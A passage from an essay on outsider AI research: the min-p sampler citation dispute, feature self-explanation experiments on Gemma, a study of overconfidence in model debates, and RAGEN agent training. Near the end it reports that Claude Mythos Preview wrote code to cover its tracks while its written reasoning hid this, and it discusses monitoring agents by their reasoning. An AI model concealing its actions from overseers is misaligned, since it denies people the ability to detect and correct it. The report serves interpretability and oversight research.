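Schaeffer and colleagues added up the GitHub stars of eight leading language-model projects and got about 453,000, less than half the claimed total. When they asked where the figures came from, Nguyen and colleagues said they had searched GitHub for the rule's name. Nguyen and colleagues now explain that the search produced many false positives, and they withdrew both numbers before the final conference version.

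In 2026 Schaeffer called the numbers "fabricated", whereas the 2025 critique had called them "unsubstantiated" and "preposterous". The authors' explanation describes a careless search. That is a serious mistake in a paper that reviewers praised for its popularity, but it is different from making numbers up.

The replacement figures are more careful but still flattering. The paper now says that min-p is part of Transformers, vLLM and SGLang, which together have over 350,000 stars, and that more than 290,000 repositories depend on Transformers. The critics compare this to publishing a book and claiming credit for the library. Most people who install Transformers may never touch the min-p setting. A narrower search found more than 13,000 files that mention min-p alongside other sampling settings. This count is closer to a measure of use, though it covers files rather than projects or people.

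### After the critique

Schaeffer says that conferences rejected the critique more than once, and that ICML, another large machine learning conference, referred it for an ethics review in 2026 over possible "insinuations of misconduct". Meanwhile, other researchers were using min-p. *Artificial Hivemind*, which won a best paper award at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, found that different language models give very similar answers. The researchers tried min-p as a remedy, but 81% of pairs of answers were still highly similar, and they concluded that the solution has to come from training.

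Schaeffer objects that nobody had shown that min-p increases diversity, so its failure is little evidence of what a better sampler could do. The objection fairly limits the conclusion about training, but the experiment is still useful to anyone who hoped that min-p itself would help.

Schaeffer has a similar complaint about an ICLR 2026 oral paper on a newer sampling rule, which used min-p as one of its main baselines. When the paper's team tried more top-p settings on one model, top-p scored 0.264 and the new rule scored 0.267.

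### Adoption and community research

Transformers, vLLM and SGLang all include min-p, which shows that people without a large laboratory behind them can get an idea into the standard tools. The rule needs only a few lines of code and hardly slows the model down, so maintainers could easily add it and let users decide whether to use it. But its inclusion doesn't show how many people use it or whether it improves their results.

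Unsloth, which publishes compressed models, recommends min-p for its version of DeepSeek-R1 to help avoid very rare tokens. Tajwar and colleagues used min-p at temperature 1.5 to generate training data for AI agents, after finding that it gave more varied data than other samplers while staying accurate. Both examples include specific reasons for choosing min-p, which makes them more informative than the star counts, but neither is a controlled test of whether min-p is better in general.

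The dispute also supports the argument that open weights help research. The critics found the missing baseline because Nguyen's team had posted the raw ratings, and they could run their own tests because anyone can download the models. But checking the paper took far more computing than many independent researchers have access to. By contrast, testing Mistral 7B at one temperature in the original experiments took two to five minutes.

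## Safety research from outside the large laboratories

In August 2024, Nguyen tried to improve a method for getting Gemma 2B, a small open-weight model from Google, to describe its own internal activity. They worked from a copy of another team's public notebook and posted the results as comments on LessWrong.

### How a model can explain its own features

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, about two thousand in Gemma 2B, and each layer updates the list. Researchers would like to identify the concepts these lists represent. But a model represents far more concepts than the list has numbers, so each number plays a part in many concepts and means little by itself.

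A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits each list into separate features. It learns to write a list x as a sum, x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where b is a constant, each d is the fixed direction of one feature (itself a list of two thousand numbers), and each f is how strongly that feature is active. Training penalises both errors in the sum and having many features active at once, so each list is described by a few features out of thousands. For the token "Lyon", for example, a "France" feature might be strongly active and a "city" feature less so.

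The autoencoder does not name its features, so someone has to work out what each one stands for. Researchers usually collect the passages in which a feature is most active and prompt a larger model to identify what they have in common, which takes a lot of data and often a paid closed model. In *Self-explaining SAE features*, Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024) instead prompted Gemma to define the word "X". As the model processed the question, they replaced its internal numbers at "X" with a feature's direction, multiplied by a chosen strength. Gemma then defined "X" as if it were a word with that meaning. The definitions contradicted one another when the strength was too low and became too vague to be useful when it was too high.

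The team compared these explanations with the labels on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, by checking 100 features by hand where the two seemed to disagree. With generous marking, only the new method was right on 33 and only the existing label was right on 9. With strict marking, the figures were 20 and 21. The existing labels came from GPT-3.5, a weak model even then, and the team was marking its own method, so the comparison shows only that the new method is worth trying as a shortcut. The method often gave the general sense of a word but not the word itself. For example, one feature was active on words that begin with "char", and the method gave "a give or gift" as an explanation, presumably from "charity".

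### Nguyen's changes

Nguyen first shortened the prompt to little more than the placeholder and a question mark. Replacing "word" with "concept" or "number" had changed the explanations, which suggested that the rest of the prompt was affecting them. At high strengths, the explanations also drifted towards letters of the alphabet, because the model was treating the placeholder, "X", as a letter. Nguyen replaced it with a special token that Gemma reserves for unrecognised text. Nguyen estimated that after both changes, the "char" feature produced its exact token about 80% of the time.

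The definitions were still poor. One answer defined "char" as an informal word for an interesting, charming or odd person or thing. The model had recovered the letters but made up the meaning, and a reader who didn't already know the answer could not have told which part to trust.

In an update on 28 August, Nguyen inserted two features together by adding the directions for "France" and "capital cities" and dividing the total by two, and got answers about Paris. Sometimes the model produced a regional capital or a description of a town instead, which Nguyen thought was fair, since the "capital cities" feature also covered regional capitals. Nguyen was interested in combining features partly because of AI safety, as they expected ideas such as harm, intent and danger to be spread across several features that make no sense to people individually. Paris is a much easier case, because both features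 have clear names and the expected answer is obvious.

Clément Dumas suggested inserting features at an earlier layer. This made the explanations clearer and more direct, but Nguyen was wary of relying on it because the features came from later layers, and a direction may not mean the same thing in an earlier one. Multiplying the inserted numbers by two to five helped slightly with longer prompts but risked damaging the model's abilities.

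Several other ideas failed. Adding words such as "means" made the answers fuzzier, and repeating the placeholder up to 50 times didn't help. Nguyen also could not reproduce many of the more complex examples in the original post. A feature the post described as "opposites" produced references to the People's Republic of China in both Nguyen's notebook and the original one. Nguyen suspected the notebook was loading the wrong model and kept to simple features.

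The change Nguyen was most excited about combined the shortcut with the usual method. They took five to ten passages in which a feature was active, replaced the active words with the placeholder, and inserted the feature there. Gemma then named "compile" every time, at strengths from 10 to 100. The original method had struggled to produce that word too. But the passages contain strong clues. A person could probably guess the missing word in a sentence about using web beacons to "___ information". Nguyen did not report a test with the same passages and no inserted feature, so it is hard to tell how much the feature contributed. The new prompt also failed on a feature for pairs of names, which the shorter prompt had handled better.

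Nobody replied to Nguyen in the thread, although the post's authors answered other readers. When one reader asked how they had decided which explanations were correct, they said they used their own judgement, which they called "potentially very inaccurate". The same caution applies to Nguyen's estimates that the method was over 90% precise on simple word features and worked on 70–80% of complex ones. These are one person's impressions of a few features, but they are good enough to suggest what to test next.

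All of this work needed the weights. To overwrite numbers halfway through a calculation, a researcher has to run the model and stop it between layers, which users of a closed model usually can't do. Training the autoencoder also takes a lot of computing power and access to the model's internal activity. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), who built Gemma Scope, a large set of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, wrote that the cost of training a full set limits research outside industry. Google DeepMind (2024) released Gemma Scope with more than 400 autoencoders and over 30 million features, many of which probably overlap. Outsiders can now skip the training, which is the most expensive step, but mostly for models that a large company has chosen to open up.

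### Confidence in debates between models

Nguyen's next safety project, *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They’ll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025), used only prompts to test whether language models can judge their own chances of winning a debate. Nguyen and Pradyumna Shyama Prasad, who was at the National University of Singapore, had ten models debate policy questions over three rounds. After each round, both debaters privately rated their chance of winning from 0 to 100.

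The design can reveal overconfidence without anyone knowing who won. Exactly one side wins, so the two models' estimates of their own chances should add up to 100%. If both are 80%, at least one model is overconfident. The average across both sides should be 50%, even if a topic favours one of them.

The experiment consisted of 240 debates, 60 in each of four arrangements. When different models faced each other, their average confidence in winning rose from 72.9% at the start to about 83% by the last round. In 61.7% of these debates, both sides ended by claiming at least a 75% chance of victory. Among models that debated copies of themselves, average confidence rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. In a third arrangement, each model was told that it was facing a copy and had exactly a 50% chance of winning. Average confidence started at 50.0% and still rose to 57.1%. In the fourth, copies could see each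 other's ratings, and confidence also rose.

The third result is the most informative. A model might reasonably think it had argued better than its copy in a particular debate, but the copy should then have lowered its own rating by about as much. Telling the models the odds removed much of their overconfidence. It still grew, but only slightly, and by far less than it did without the reminder.

The experiment can't easily show whether a high rating reflects a mistaken belief or a performance, because the models had instructions to argue for a side and may have been playing a confident debater. The private notes they wrote with their ratings sometimes didn't match them, which makes it harder to say what either one measures. Policy debates are also an unusual task, and all ten models are now old. The result needs repeating on newer models before anyone applies it to the AI agents of late 2026.

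The findings bear on a proposal for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. In this proposal, described in *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025), two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human judge picks the winner. The competition is supposed to reward honest arguments. This can still work with overconfident debaters, as long as the judge weighs the arguments and ignores how sure each side sounds. Overconfidence is more dangerous when there is neither an opponent nor a judge. A person who asks an AI agent whether its plan will work may be relying on the kind of self-assessment that did badly in these tests.

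Four of the ten models had open weights: Gemma 3 27B, QwQ-32B, DeepSeek's chat model and a small version of DeepSeek-R1. The other six, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, were closed. The authors reached the models through an API, a service that takes prompts and returns answers. They spent about $13 and had no institutional funding. A follow-up study could use Gemma 3 27B's open weights and the features Neuronpedia now hosts for it to see which features are active when the model gives an inflated rating.

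### RAGEN

Nguyen, listed with Singapore Management University, is also one of 18 co-authors on a larger project, *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The team trained small Qwen models to act as agents in three simple games and a simulated online shop by rewarding them for success. In the games, the models often improved at first and then collapsed into repetitive reasoning, which the team calls an "Echo Trap". Training on the cases with the most varied results delayed or prevented the collapse. The models also wrote less and less reasoning, and could earn high rewards even when it was incoherent. That matters for anyone who hopes to supervise an agent by reading its reasoning, although these were tiny models on small tasks. The work required access to the models' weights, because training changes them. A 2026 follow-up without Nguyen, *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues), found a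 collapse in which the reasoning looks varied but doesn't depend on the question, which the usual measure of variety can't detect.

### Nguyen's advice to newcomers

Nguyen has described entering the field in several undated comments on the EA Forum. One is about impostor syndrome. Nguyen expected a newcomer to be intimidated by someone with a job at a famous AI company and a top PhD. Nguyen's own impostor syndrome faded after about a year of doing more research and sending people "dumb practical questions", such as which cloud settings to use for a training run, which always got helpful replies. The Gemma experiments are another example of why asking is worthwhile, since someone else had the idea of using earlier layers.

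*Suggestion for EAGs/EAGx* is Nguyen's advice to people attending effective altruism conferences. Nguyen reads the whole attendee list to find people to meet, but can't do much with a profile that says only that someone is trying to get into alignment research. Even the title of a paper would help, and people without a project could list ideas that fascinate them. This is sensible advice for getting a first conversation, though it helps only people who can get onto a conference's attendee list.

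Nguyen also wrote that it seems easy to feel "alienated and demoralised" in AI safety, because the stakes are vague, most people have no opinion on the subject, and the work "never quite feels like 'saving a life'". They thought donating to global health or animal welfare felt more direct. Nguyen imagined a young software developer who joins the field to do something meaningful but finds that it feels much like a normal job, and asked whether others felt the same.

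### What outsiders can still contribute

Benjamin Sturgeon, who directs strategy at AI Safety South Africa, had a similar worry in 2026. Anthropic had just described Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company decided not to release it publicly, and Sturgeon wondered whether there was any point in doing safety research outside the companies. Outsiders usually can't see whether a company uses their work. In the interview *Contributing to Technical Research in the AI Safety End Game*, he says he read Anthropic's long report on the model closely and found it encouraging, because it showed the company using techniques that outsiders had helped develop.

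One of these techniques, the activation verbalizer, turns a model's internal activity into text. It has the same aim as the method Nguyen was trying to improve, although there is no sign that Nguyen's comments influenced it. A researcher whom Sturgeon knew from MATS, a training programme for people entering AI safety, worked on it after several other ideas had failed. Anthropic applied the tool to Mythos Preview's activity while the model was writing code to cover its tracks. The output included phrases about avoiding suspicion and detection, but the model's written reasoning did not.

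This helps safety because a supervisor reading only the transcript would have missed the problem. Still, a verbalizer can presumably produce fluent text that doesn't match the activity, as Gemma did when it defined "char". Here the code itself showed that the model was hiding something, which makes the tool's output much easier to believe.

Sturgeon's other example is emotion vectors. Researchers compare a model's activity on pairs of sentences, such as one in which someone watches "sadly" as a child is driven away and the same sentence without "sadly". Subtracting one from the other gives a direction for sadness, which they can add to the model's activity to change its output. A member of Anthropic's fellowship programme worked on this, and Sturgeon thought that a separate group inside the company had come up with the same idea independently. If so, the company would probably have had the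 technique anyway.

Both examples come from people with mentors and contacts, which many independent researchers lack. Sturgeon thinks Anthropic adopted the verbalizer quickly partly because its developer had started working with Anthropic staff, and says the companies somewhat prefer research done in-house. Money is another barrier. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* put the cost of training a leading model in 2025 at hundreds of millions of dollars, and noted that the top models are closed to everyone but their developers. An outsider can test such a model with prompts for a few dollars, as Prasad and Nguyen did, but usually needs the company's help to study its internal workings.

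Researchers outside the large laboratories can do plenty of safety work on open models without asking permission. Kruger's *60 Layers of Interpretability* describes a public set of autoencoders for all 60 layers of Google's Gemma 4 31B. Each layer has 43,008 features, about 2.6 million in total, and the release includes labels for 3,000 of them, written by Claude and GPT-4o. A model that could reliably label its own features would make the rest much cheaper to label.
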